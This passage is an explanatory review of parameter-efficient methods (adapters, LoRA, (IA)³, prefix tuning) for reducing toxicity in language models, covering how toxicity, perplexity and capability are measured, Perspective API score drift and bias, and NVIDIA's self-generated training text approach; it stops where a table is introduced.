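# Parameter-efficient methods for reducing toxicity in language models with frozen weights

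## What is frozen, what is trained, and what is claimed

A language model is a program that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most of that adjustment happens in pretraining, when the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, much of it from the web. A model trained this way can summarise an article or answer a question, but it can also produce slurs. Researchers use "detoxification" for any later step that makes such output rarer.

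One way to detoxify a model is to train it further and update every weight. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning instead freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small added part, often less than one percent of the model's size. Its inventors mainly wanted to save memory and storage. Researchers working on toxicity were also drawn to it because a model that keeps its original weights might keep more of its general ability.

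### Why harmless prompts lead to insults

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman and colleagues (2020) split about 100,000 sentences from web pages in half and gave the first halves to five language models as prompts. Most of the prompts were non-toxic. GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries for 48% of the non-toxic prompts, and this share ranged from 44% to 60% across the five models. Any single continuation was much less likely to be toxic. If every prompt carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% per continuation would give 48% over 25 tries.

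A language model reproduces what tends to follow a phrase in its training text, and on the web some of that is abuse. Gehman and colleagues scored the roughly eight million documents behind GPT-2 and found 4.3% of them toxic, or about 340,000 documents. In an open replica of that corpus, the share was 2.1%. Many of the harmless prompts that led every model to produce toxic text contained an opening quotation mark or the first half of a stock phrase, such as "full of", presumably because rude words follow these often enough in web text.

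Increasing model size does little to reduce toxicity. In *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, Wang, Ping and colleagues compared five models with between 126 million and 530 billion weights, all pretrained on the same corpus. The larger models were much better at reading comprehension and common-sense questions, but for every model, between 57% and 59% of all prompts, including toxic ones, led to at least one toxic continuation. Wang, Ping and colleagues concluded that toxicity comes from the training data, not model size.

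### What "toxic" means

Most of this research uses the definition of toxicity from the Perspective API, a free scoring service run by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A toxic comment is defined as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. The service scores a short text from 0 to 1, and researchers usually count a score of 0.5 or more as toxic.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study the service. They criticize the definition, arguing that toxic comments do not reliably drive people away, and cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time users spent there. They also found that the published definition requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, while the annotators whose labels underlie the scores could mark a comment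 as toxic on either ground alone. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day.

The definition also concerns manner more than consequences. "Poor people don't deserve to live in nice houses", an example from Wang and colleagues, counts as toxic even though it contains no swearword, so a list of banned words would miss it. A courteous explanation of how to make a weapon is dangerous but not toxic in this sense. Some later work on refusals targets this second kind of harm, so its results are not interchangeable with results on toxicity.

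### Full fine-tuning and domain-adaptive training

Full fine-tuning can change any of a model's pretrained weights. If Φ stands for those weights, the result is Φ + ΔΦ, where the update ΔΦ contains as many numbers as Φ. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) puts the memory needed to fully fine-tune GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, at 1.2 terabytes. Each fine-tuned version then takes up another 350 gigabytes of storage.

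Domain-adaptive training is defined by the text used for training, not by which weights are updated. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining models on text from a single field, such as biomedical papers or product reviews, which improved their performance on classification tasks from that field. Gehman and colleagues applied the same approach to non-toxic text. They scored web documents with the Perspective API, kept the non-toxic ones and continued GPT-2's training on them. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23% for non-toxic prompts and from 88% to 59% for toxic prompts. Training on the toxic documents instead raised the figure for non-toxic prompts to 77%.

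This procedure still trains the model to predict the next token, but in polite text. It doesn't mark insults as forbidden. Polite continuations become more probable, and others become less probable because the probabilities must add up to one. The same objective puts other abilities at risk. A few hundred thousand polite web pages cover only a small part of what the model could do before, and the objective does not penalise it for getting worse at anything they leave out. When all weights are trainable, training can change those that arithmetic or translation depends on.

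Domain-adaptive training that updates all of a model's weights became the usual baseline for parameter-efficient methods. But researchers can choose the training text and the trainable weights independently, so they can train an adapter on the same nontoxic text. If a comparison changes both the text and the set of trainable weights, researchers can't tell which change made the difference.

### Adapters

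The models in this research are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its hidden state, and updates it through a stack of layers, each with two steps. The attention step brings in information from other tokens. Every token has a query, a key and a value, and the output for a token is a weighted average of the values, where each weight depends on how well that value's key matches the token's query. The feed-forward step then processes each token separately. Both steps consist largely of multiplication by weight matrices, and the lighter methods intervene at different points in this computation.

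Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, inserted small two-layer networks called adapters after the attention step and again after the feed-forward step. An adapter changes the hidden state h as follows:

h ← h + U f(D h)

The matrix D projects the hidden state from d numbers down to m, where m is much smaller than d. The function f is a simple nonlinearity, such as one that sets negative values to zero, and U projects the result back up to d numbers. The "h +" at the front is the residual connection, which adds the original hidden state to the adapter's output. Training begins with D and U close to zero, so at first the model behaves almost as it did without the adapter.

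Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, including the biases of its projections. In practice, the total came to between 0.5% and 8% of the original model's parameters. The attention and feed-forward matrices stay frozen. Houlsby and colleagues also trained new layer-normalisation parameters, a small set that rescales hidden states, so "frozen" is slightly too strong for their version.

Adapters slow the model down because they remain in it as extra steps. On a mid-sized GPT-2, Hu and colleagues measured a slowdown of 20% to 30% for single short inputs and 2% to 3% for large batches of long ones.

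### LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, avoids the slowdown. Where the model multiplies an input x by a frozen weight matrix W, Hu and colleagues added a second path beside it:

h = Wx + BAx

Only A and B are trainable. A is a wide, short matrix that reduces x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B is a tall, narrow matrix that expands them to full size. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the product BA is zero and training starts from exactly the original model. A fixed scaling factor on BAx sets how much the new path contributes to the output.

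A 4096 by 4096 weight matrix W has 16,777,216 weights. With rank 16, A and B each have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 entries, which makes 131,072 trainable numbers in total, or 0.78% of the number in W. Their product BA is still a full 4096 by 4096 matrix, so adding it to W can change every weight. The rank restricts the kind of change, because BAx is a mixture of the same 16 directions, the columns of B, for every input x.

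After training, a developer can compute W + BA once and store it in place of W. The model then runs at its original speed, and subtracting BA recovers W. On GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced training memory from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They attached LoRA only to matrices in the attention step, not to the feed-forward networks.

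### (IA)³

A still smaller intervention comes from Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*. Their method, (IA)³, adds no matrices. It multiplies activations, the numbers a layer computes along the way, by a trainable vector l:

h ← l ⊙ h

The symbol ⊙ means that each number in h is multiplied by the corresponding number in l. Each layer has three such vectors, one each for the keys, the values and the inner activations of the feed-forward network. All multipliers start at one, which leaves the model unchanged. Training can scale an activation or reverse its sign, but it cannot combine two activations into a new one at that point, as an adapter or LoRA can. Training leaves all pretrained matrices unchanged, but here too a developer can fold the multipliers into them afterwards.

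### Prefix tuning and soft prompts

Other methods leave the model's layers unchanged and add to its input. In ordinary prompting, a user writes an instruction before the text. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, replaced the written instruction with a soft prompt, a matrix P of p vectors that need not match any real word. A transformer first turns the n tokens of its input into a matrix X of n vectors. The soft prompt goes before these, so the model receives [P; X]. Training changes only P. For a model with 11 billion weights, a soft prompt of five vectors had 20,480 parameters.

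Prefix tuning, introduced in *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021), supplies trainable vectors at every layer, not only at the input. These vectors join the attention keys and values, so all later tokens can attend to them as if they were earlier words. This gives training more parameters to adjust. When Li and Liang trained only the input vectors on a table-to-text task, quality dropped markedly.

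He, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*, showed that prefix tuning is closer to an adapter than it looks. For each attention head, one of several attention units working in parallel, its effect is

h ← (1 − λ)h + λΔh

Here h is the head's output without the prefix, Δh is a mixture of the prefix's value vectors, and λ is the share of attention that goes to the prefix. In *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023) wrote the other methods in the same style, with a change of BAx for LoRA and (l − 1) ⊙ h for (IA)³, and used those expressions to reverse a trained module's effect.

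### Why a small update might spare other abilities

One argument for freezing the weights is that a rank-16 update can push a layer's output in only 16 directions, which leaves less room to overwrite unrelated skills than unrestricted changes to 16.8 million weights. Another is that freezing them preserves the general knowledge they gained from pretraining on broad text. Li and Liang made this second argument and gave some evidence for it. They trained a mid-sized GPT-2 to describe data tables, then tested it on subjects not in the training set. Full fine-tuning scored 27.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written descriptions, against 45.6 for prefix tuning and 48.3 for a larger adapter. The gap was much smaller with a bigger GPT-2, where full fine-tuning scored 43.1 and prefix tuning 47.7. They called the reason for the advantage an open question.

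Houlsby and colleagues made the stronger claim that a model with adapters has "perfect memory" of earlier tasks. That holds in the setting they had in mind, where each task has its own adapter and the operator swaps between them. A detoxification adapter, however, has to stay in place for every request, including requests for code or a translation, because nobody knows beforehand which reply would have been abusive. Removing the adapter restores the original model, including its toxicity.

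Freezing W does not freeze the layer's output, because the added part also affects it. LoRA leaves the output unchanged only when the added term BAx is zero, which is not the case for a typical input. A prefix always receives some attention because the attention formula gives every key a positive weight, so λ, the prefix's share of attention, is never exactly zero. He et al. note that modifying one hidden state also indirectly influences all the hidden states computed after it.

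Training a small number of parameters can still have a large effect. In a model with 11 billion weights, the soft prompts of Lester and colleagues matched full fine-tuning on a set of language-understanding tasks with more than 20,000 times fewer task-specific parameters. If so few parameters can turn a general text predictor into a specialist, they can presumably also do damage. Researchers therefore need to measure how much the model forgets rather than infer it from the parameter count.

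### Three claims about the lighter methods

Papers often say that a parameter-efficient method "works as well" or offers "a better trade-off". Such phrases can cover three different claims.

The most modest claim is that a parameter-efficient method reduces toxicity as much as full fine-tuning while using fewer resources. To support it, an experiment must show that the two methods reach about the same toxicity, and then compare their memory, storage or time. It need not show that the parameter-efficient method does less damage to the model. Resource use at inference also varies by method. LoRA adds no running time once merged into the model's weights, while an adapter slows the model down and a soft prompt takes up part of the context window.

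A second claim is that parameter-efficient methods do less damage to the model for the same reduction in toxicity. To test this, the experimenter has to bring both methods to the same toxicity before comparing anything else. With their largest models, Wang and colleagues stopped training the adapters once toxicity was close to that of the version with all weights trained, then compared perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text.

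The remaining claim is that parameter-efficient methods remove more toxicity for the same loss of quality. Testing it requires the opposite design, which holds perplexity or another measure of quality constant and compares toxicity. Wang and colleagues trained adapters for a model of 1.3 billion weights until perplexity was about the same as after full training. The model with adapters was slightly more toxic than the fully trained one.

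Suppose, with invented numbers, that LoRA lowers the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 50% to 40% and hardly affects perplexity, while full fine-tuning lowers it to 25% and raises perplexity noticeably. This result supports none of the three claims, because LoRA also removed less toxicity, and a shorter run of full fine-tuning might have given the same result. A fair comparison would stop both methods at several points and plot toxicity against damage for each. If one method's curve lies below the other's throughout, the claims about less damage and more detoxification are both true for that method. If the curves cross, the better method depends on how much detoxification one wants. If LoRA never gets below 40%, the two methods can't be compared at 25%.

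## How toxicity, perplexity and capability are measured

Placing two methods on such a curve requires measuring both toxicity and damage. Most of the experiments measure toxicity with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of half-sentences that Gehman and colleagues made from web text. Damage is measured as a rise in perplexity or a loss of accuracy on unrelated tasks.

### The RealToxicityPrompts test

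Gehman and colleagues scored web sentences with the Perspective API and took 25,000 from each quarter of its scale, because toxic sentences are too rare online for a random sample to contain many. They then split each sentence in half, scored the halves separately, and used the opening halves as prompts. About 22,000 prompts scored as toxic and 77,000 as non-toxic. Since half of the full sentences had scored above 0.5, more than a third of the "non-toxic" prompts must be harmless openings of toxic sentences, which makes the test harsher than everyday use.

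The model under test continues each prompt 25 times, with up to 20 tokens per continuation. The continuations differ because the model picks each token at random, usually from the smallest set of candidates whose probabilities add up to 0.9 (nucleus sampling). The Perspective API then scores each continuation without its prompt. If s_ij is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are N prompts, the two standard metrics are:

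expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) Σ_i max_j s_ij

toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which max_j s_ij ≥ 0.5

Suppose the most toxic continuations of three prompts score 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. The expected maximum toxicity is then 0.5, and the toxicity probability is 33%. GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) point out in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* that a Perspective score expresses how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. An expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 therefore doesn't mean that the worst continuations were half as severe as they could be. Hartmann and colleagues add that Jigsaw normalised the scores on data that was half toxic, which no real collection of text resembles, so a score of 0.5 doesn't mean that half of the web texts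 with that score are toxic.

Toxicity probability looks high because a prompt counts if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If every continuation had a 3% chance of being toxic, 1 − 0.97^25 = 53% of prompts would yield at least one toxic continuation. In practice, some prompts are far riskier than others, and a prompt with several toxic continuations still counts only once, so a toxicity probability of 53% implies an average rate per continuation above 3%.

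Toxicity probability, the chance that at least one of a prompt's continuations is toxic, rises with the number of continuations sampled. HELM, a public benchmark that ranks language models on many tests, samples only five per prompt, so a model that produces toxic text in 3% of continuations has a toxicity probability of 14%. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) warn in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that, partly for this reason, HELM's toxicity figures are not comparable with those of papers that follow the original protocol. HELM's main toxicity metric is the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that are toxic, which does not grow with the number sampled.

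Toxicity probability also becomes less sensitive to differences in risk as it nears 100%. A method that halves the risk per continuation from 3% to 1.5% lowers the toxicity probability from 53% to 31%. On more provocative prompts, where 16% of continuations are toxic, halving the risk lowers the toxicity probability only from 99% to 88%. Comparing methods on the same set of prompts is therefore safer than comparing their percentage reductions across sets.

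The 20-token limit also causes problems. Welbl and colleagues observed that it can cut a harmless last word down to a rude one, and that 20 tokens may be too few to judge toxicity. When they used longer continuations and removed unfinished sentences, the automatic scores tended to agree better with human ratings.

### Held-out perplexity and output perplexity

To compute perplexity, one takes a text of N tokens and notes the probability p that the model gave to each token that actually came next:

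perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their product is 0.0025, the inverse of that is 400, and the fourth root of 400 is 4.47, which is the perplexity. This is about the same uncertainty as picking each token from four or five equally likely options. Perfect prediction gives a perplexity of 1. If the model gives any token in the text a probability of zero, perplexity is infinite, as happened when Wang and colleagues banned a list of swearwords outright. Some papers instead report the loss per token, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. A loss of 2.37 is a perplexity of 10.7.

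Papers on detoxification use this formula for two different measurements, often under the same name. Held-out perplexity measures how well the changed model predicts human text that it was not trained on. Wang and colleagues used a reserved part of the pretraining corpus, which covers many subjects, so held-out perplexity rises if the model has become worse at predicting any common kind of text.

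Some of the rise in perplexity is intended, because a detoxified model should assign low probability to abusive text, and held-out web text contains some. Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on only the least toxic documents in a set of web text. Compared with a model trained on the full set, its loss was 0.90 per token higher on the most toxic held-out documents (a 146% rise in perplexity) and 0.17 higher on the least toxic ones (a 19% rise). The 19% is the better estimate of damage, so it helps to measure perplexity on non-toxic text separately. Wang and colleagues did this as a check and saw the same trends as on their full held-out set.

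Held-out perplexity can also miss serious failures, because it is computed on existing text rather than on the model's output. Welbl and colleagues proved this for filters that discard unwanted output. Suppose a filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least ε. The filtered model then assigns that text at least ε times its original probability, so the loss per token on a text of n tokens rises by at most −(1/n) ln ε. A filter that discarded 99 out of 100 texts about women would nearly eliminate women from the output, but it would raise the loss per token on a 100-token text about a woman by at most 0.046, which increases perplexity by less than 5%.

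To compute output perplexity, researchers have the changed model write continuations, then use a second, usually larger model to compute how probable they are. Garbled text scores badly, so researchers treat this as a measure of fluency. But dull or repetitive text is easy to predict and can score very well. *Parameter-Efficient Detoxification with Contrastive Decoding* (Niu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) therefore also reports diversity, measured as the number of distinct two-word and three-word sequences divided by the length of the text. Output perplexity also doesn't measure whether the model can still answer a question or translate a sentence. If it is a plain average over continuations, a few garbled ones can dominate it.

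### DExperts, measured both ways

DExperts shows how much the choice of perplexity matters. It is a decoding method, meaning that it changes how a model's next token is picked and leaves the model itself alone. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, combined an unchanged GPT-2 large with two models that they had fine-tuned on online comments, an "expert" on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on toxic ones. At each step, all three give every possible next token a raw score, or logit. With z for the base model's logits, z⁺ for the expert's and z⁻ for the anti-expert's, the next token comes from

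softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and α sets the strength of the steering. The method therefore multiplies each token's original probability by (P⁺/P⁻)^α and rescales the results to sum to one. Suppose the base model gives an insult a probability of 0.10, the expert 0.01 and the anti-expert 0.05. The ratio P⁺/P⁻ is 0.2, so with α = 2, the value Liu and colleagues chose, the insult keeps 4% of its weight, or 0.004 before rescaling. A word to which the expert and anti-expert assign equal probability keeps all of its weight.

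Liu and colleagues used the larger GPT-2 XL to compute the perplexity of generated text. A year later, Wang and colleagues applied DExperts to their own model of 1.3 billion weights and measured perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on nine tasks.

| Measure | Base model | Before | With DExperts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | GPT-2 large | 52% | 13% |
| Output perplexity | GPT-2 large | 25.45 | 32.41 |
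| Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | 1.3-billion-weight model | 51% | 11% |
| Held-out perplexity | 1.3-billion-weight model | 10.18 | 19.87 |
| Average accuracy on nine tasks | 1.3-billion-weight model | 54.3 | 46.2 |

The reduction in toxicity is nearly the same in both experiments, but the side effects look very different. In one, output perplexity rose by 27%, and human raters who compared pairs of continuations found DExperts as fluent as plain GPT-2. In the other, held-out perplexity almost doubled, and the 1.3-billion-weight model with DExperts did worse on both perplexity and accuracy than an untreated model a tenth of its size, which had a perplexity of 17.76 and an accuracy of 46.7.

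The two experiments used different base models, and Wang and colleagues trained their expert and anti-expert on web documents rather than comments, so the gap between a 27% rise and a 95% rise is not entirely due to the metric. Still, the choice of metric could plausibly produce a gap of this kind. When DExperts generates text, tokens are selected only from those to which the base model already assigns high probability, so the text stays fluent. Human text contains many less likely tokens, such as names and technical terms, and the steering can change their probabilities in arbitrary ways that output perplexity would not measure.

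*UniDetox* (2025) tested the method and several alternatives on three models with about seven billion weights each, and the results varied from model to model.

### Capability scores

A capability score is accuracy on tasks unrelated to toxicity. Wang and colleagues averaged accuracy over nine such tasks, including yes-or-no questions about a passage, common-sense puzzles and LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage. They gave the model no worked examples. Later work on chat models tends to use mathematics and code.

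This average needs a guessing baseline because most of the tasks are multiple choice. Five of the nine have two possible answers, one has three and two have four, while guessing scores zero on LAMBADA, so guessing would average about 37. DExperts lowers the model's average from 54.3 to 46.2, which cuts its advantage over guessing nearly in half, from about 17 points to 9.

Accuracy does not always fall when perplexity rises. When Wang and colleagues continued training the same model on non-toxic web text, held-out perplexity rose from 10.18 to 10.40, but accuracy also rose, from 54.3 to 54.7. Differences this small may be noise, since another random seed or learning rate could produce them.

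Fluency ratings are a poor substitute for capability scores because a model can still write decent sentences after losing much of its ability to follow a passage. After the strictest filtering by Welbl and colleagues, accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests this ability, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Yet raters who compared the detoxified models' text with the standard model's found almost no difference in grammar, comprehensibility or consistency with the prompt.

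### Comparing methods at matched toxicity

Most tables in this literature give one row per method, with toxicity in one column and perplexity in another. In the table by Wang and colleagues, continued training on non-toxic web text lowers toxicity probability over all prompts from 59% to 43%, with a held-out perplexity of 10.40. DExperts lowers it to 18%, with a perplexity of 19.87. Neither method is better on both measures, and the table doesn't show what the perplexity would be if continued training reached 18%, or if DExperts were applied less strongly and reached only 43%.

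How much perplexity rises with a further cut in toxicity also depends on how much toxicity a method has already removed. Wang and colleagues trained all 530 billion weights of their largest model on polite text that the model itself had written. Three passes over the text lowered toxicity probability from 59% to 43% and raised perplexity from 6.27 to 7.86. Two more passes lowered toxicity by only 4 points and raised perplexity to 9.63, a larger increase than in the first three passes. If one method stops after three passes and another after five, the second will appear to damage the model more, even if both methods give the same perplexity at any given level of toxicity.

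Comparing two methods at a single level of toxicity takes less work than tracing whole curves, but it shows which is better only at that level. To trace a curve, researchers can vary the number of passes over the data for a training method, or α for DExperts.

Comparing methods at similar toxicity can still mislead if the measure of damage cannot detect the effects of one of them. Wang and colleagues combined training on self-written text with rejection sampling, which draws up to four continuations and returns a non-toxic one if it finds any. Toxicity probability was 21%, close to the 18% of DExperts, with a perplexity of 11.19 against 19.87 for DExperts and no loss of accuracy. However, rejection sampling acts on finished text, so it could not change the reported perplexity. Wang and colleagues also used the Perspective API both to choose the continuations and to score their toxicity.

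### The classifier behind the scores

Perspective scores match human ratings quite well when averaged over many texts, but less well on single texts. Wang and colleagues had people rate the worst continuations from 19 original and detoxified models, and the models' average human ratings correlated with their average Perspective scores at 0.97. Gehman and colleagues judged 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves and agreed with Perspective on 80% of them, compared with 88% for documents from the web.

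Perspective scores agree less with human ratings as detoxification gets stronger. Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate continuations that Perspective had scored above 0.75. For strongly detoxified models, the raters judged most of these continuations non-toxic. This is expected, because removing real insults makes the classifier's mistakes a larger share of the remaining high scores. A fall in toxicity probability from 5% to 1% may therefore make very little difference to a reader.

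Jigsaw has also retrained Perspective over time, without announcing every update or letting users call an older version. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the original prompts in February 2023, the number labelled toxic fell 46%, from 21,744 to 11,676. One prompt that lost its toxic label, about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. In a short summary of the work, Pozzobon (2023) reports that GPT-3's old continuations of toxic prompts had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 when first scored and 0.62 on the later version.

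The drop in toxicity scores was not uniform, so rankings changed. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the HELM benchmark, which was only about six months old, one OpenAI model moved from 35th to 23rd place in toxic fraction. The expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method published only months earlier, fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. But relative to the other methods, UDDIA now looked more toxic than in its original paper, and domain-adaptive training looked less toxic. This matters for parameter-efficient methods because their usual baseline is domain-adaptive training of all weights.

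Comparisons are most likely to mislead when researchers score a new method with the current version of the toxicity scorer but copy the baseline scores from an older paper. Because scores have tended to fall, this gives the new method an unfair advantage. Niu and colleagues, for instance, report toxicity figures for GPT-2 and five earlier methods that match those in the 2021 DExperts paper to the last digit. Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all continuations together, report the date of scoring, and assume that scores are out of date if the underlying text is not public. The prompts also need rescoring. With their old labels, the "toxic" group includes thousands of prompts that the new version rates as harmless, which makes models look safer on toxic prompts than they are.

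Perspective's errors can be larger outside English. Nogara, Pierri and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Bias*, found that it rates German text as more toxic than text in other languages. German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines had a median score of 0.132, while machine translations of them into English had a median of 0.012. Translation alone does not explain the gap, because translating Italian tweets in the same way barely changed their scores. A few exact values made up more than 10% of all scores for tweets from German-speaking countries, which suggests a fault inside Perspective's model, but no particular words accounted for it. On average, a moderator relying on the scores would act against four times as many tweets in German as in translation. Differences in a language model's Perspective scores between German and English would therefore partly reflect this bias.

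Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. After the closure, researchers cannot use Perspective to rescore old continuations or to score the output of new methods. Comparisons within one paper remain valid if the researchers scored everything at the same time. Comparisons between papers from different years are already doubtful, and researchers will be able to repair them only by rescoring all the generated text with another classifier, which requires that text to be public. To check a substitute classifier, researchers can use the Perspective scores that Hartmann and colleagues have released for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

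Detoxify and Llama Guard are already used as substitutes for Perspective. Detoxify is an open classifier trained on data from three of Jigsaw's public competitions. Researchers can keep a copy and run the same version for years, which avoids silent updates. But it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, covers seven languages where Perspective covered eighteen, and, according to its documentation, treats swearing as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent. Llama Guard is a language model with public weights that judges a text against a written policy in its prompt. The policy can cover dangerous instructions as well as insults, so Llama Guard is better suited to research on refusals. However, two teams with different policies will measure different things, and Hartmann and colleagues note that researchers have recorded prompt versions no more carefully than model versions. A toxicity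 probability of 20% from either tool is not equivalent to 20% from Perspective, even with the same prompts and the same cut-off of 0.5.

### Text by and about minorities

The classifier makes more mistakes on some kinds of text than on others, and detoxification can pass these mistakes on to the model. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) detoxified a mid-sized GPT-2 in several ways, including domain-adaptive training. They measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in African-American English, on equivalents of those tweets in what they call White-Aligned English, and on non-toxic tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

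Perplexity rose on all three sets of tweets, but least on the White-Aligned ones. With PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's hidden states as it writes, perplexity rose 2.1-fold on those tweets and 4.3-fold on tweets that mention minorities. Stronger detoxification widened the gap. With GeDi, which uses a smaller model to steer the main one, much like DExperts, perplexity on African-American English went from about three times that on White-Aligned English before steering to almost 400 times at the strongest setting. Crowdworkers also found that the detoxified models strayed from the topic more often when the prompt was in African-American English.

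Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labels. Annotators who don't know the dialect mistake it for rudeness, and because much online abuse targets minorities, words for these groups appear often in toxic comments. A model trained to avoid text labeled toxic therefore also learns to avoid using the dialect and mentioning the groups. Some of the rise in perplexity occurs because the training text came from comment sections and the test text from Twitter.

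Experiments by Welbl and colleagues, who instead filtered the training data before pretraining, support the same conclusion. Their standard model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered model did worse on the text about women. Of four ethnic groups, the standard model best predicted text about Hispanic Americans, and filtering worsened predictions most for that group. Among the filtered model's continuations that still scored as toxic, 30% contained the word "gay".

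The filtered model had a toxicity probability of 22% when given prompts in African-American English and 14% when given White-Aligned prompts. But human raters found similar, very low toxicity in samples of its output for both, so at least part of the remaining gap came from how toxicity was scored.

Later evidence of uneven effects across demographic groups is mixed for the models and clearer for the classifier. Wang and colleagues trained a model on its own filtered output and found that perplexity rose fairly evenly across groups, though somewhat more for text about Hispanic Americans. In their review, Hartmann and colleagues cite studies in which Perspective flagged LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, and implicit hate against marginalised groups too rarely. Hartmann and colleagues also argue that using Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the resulting model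 hides these errors, because a model that has learned the classifier's mistakes gets a good score from it.

Freezing a model's weights does not remove this source of bias. Training an adapter on the same filtered text also discourages the dialect, although a smaller update might have less effect. Average held-out perplexity is unlikely to reveal this bias, because African-American English makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, the web corpus that Welbl and colleagues used. If perplexity doubled on those documents and stayed the same elsewhere, the average loss per token would rise by about 0.0005 nats.

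## Adapters on models of up to 530 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues, a team from NVIDIA and three American universities, reported in 2022 that adapters detoxify a language model with less damage than full fine-tuning. They experimented on five models that shared the general design of GPT-3 and had between 126 million and 530 billion weights. The largest, a version of Megatron-Turing NLG, was about three times the size of GPT-3. The team trained all the weights of each model on polite text, then tried adapters on the three largest models and prefix tuning on the one with 1.3 billion weights.

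### A model that writes its own training text

Gehman and colleagues had taken their polite text from the web. Wang and colleagues had each model write its own. They call the procedure SGEAT, short for self-generation enabled domain-adaptive training, and its most effective version has four steps:

1. The model writes 100,000 documents without any prompt. The researchers score them with the Perspective API, keep the least toxic quarter and cut each of those 25,000 documents in half. The first halves become prompts.
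2. The model continues each prompt four times, for up to 1,000 tokens, which gives 100,000 new documents. One prompt lists the members of an English rock band, and the continuation goes on to its albums and record label.
3. The researchers score the new documents and keep the least toxic half.
4. They train the model on these 50,000 documents for three epochs, or passes over the text.

When full fine-tuning and adapter training use the same 50,000 documents, any difference in the results must come from which weights were trained or how long the training ran.

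For comparison, Wang and colleagues also trained the models on web text that Gehman and colleagues had filtered, keeping the least toxic 2% of about 7.5 million documents. This left 150,000 documents, three times as many as SGEAT uses. The web text was also slightly less toxic than the self-written text, with an average Perspective score of 0.01 against 0.03. Yet training on it reduced toxicity less. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, toxicity probability over all prompts fell from 59% to 43% with web text and to 37% with self-written text.

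The politeness of a training text alone is therefore a poor guide to how much it will reduce a model's toxicity. In one variant, Wang and colleagues had the model write all its documents from a single, very polite prompt. Perspective rated the documents as almost free of toxicity, but training on them lowered toxicity probability only to 52%. The researchers attribute this to a lack of variety, since documents that all start the same way cover few of the contexts in which insults occur. A handwritten prompt announcing kind and respectful text resulted in 43%, while one announcing text free of rudeness raised toxicity probability to 62%. Using no prompt resulted in 38%, so the elaborate first step lowered toxicity probability by only one percentage point more than the simplest version.

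Wang and colleagues offer two reasons why self-written text works better. First, it consists of what the model tends to write anyway, so training acts on the kind of text that will appear in use. The untreated model's perplexity was lower on self-written text (5.98) than on the filtered web text (7.93). Second, training on self-written text removes the mismatch known as exposure bias, in which the model learns to predict each token from text written by people but in use continues its own output.

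The training text can also come from a different model. When Wang and colleagues trained their smallest model on documents written by their 1.3-billion-parameter model, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.56 to 0.41, compared with 0.39 when it trained on its own documents. *UniDetox* likewise reports that text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL made other developers' models less toxic.

Training on self-written text raises perplexity more than training on web text. For the model with 1.3 billion weights, perplexity rose from 10.18 to 11.19 with self-written text and to 10.40 with web text. Part of this gap may come from the test, because the held-out text and the web text both come from the pretraining corpus. Self-written text also contains fewer rare words, since nucleus sampling drops the least likely tokens at every step, and a model trained on it probably becomes worse at predicting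 them. These problems affect comparisons between the two texts, but not between adapters and full fine-tuning on the same text.

### Larger models are harder to detoxify

A one-point rise in perplexity is a much bigger change for a model that starts at 6 than for one that starts at 18. The table below therefore converts the perplexities that Wang and colleagues report into added loss per token in nats, ln(perplexity after / perplexity before). All the treated models underwent full fine-tuning for three epochs.

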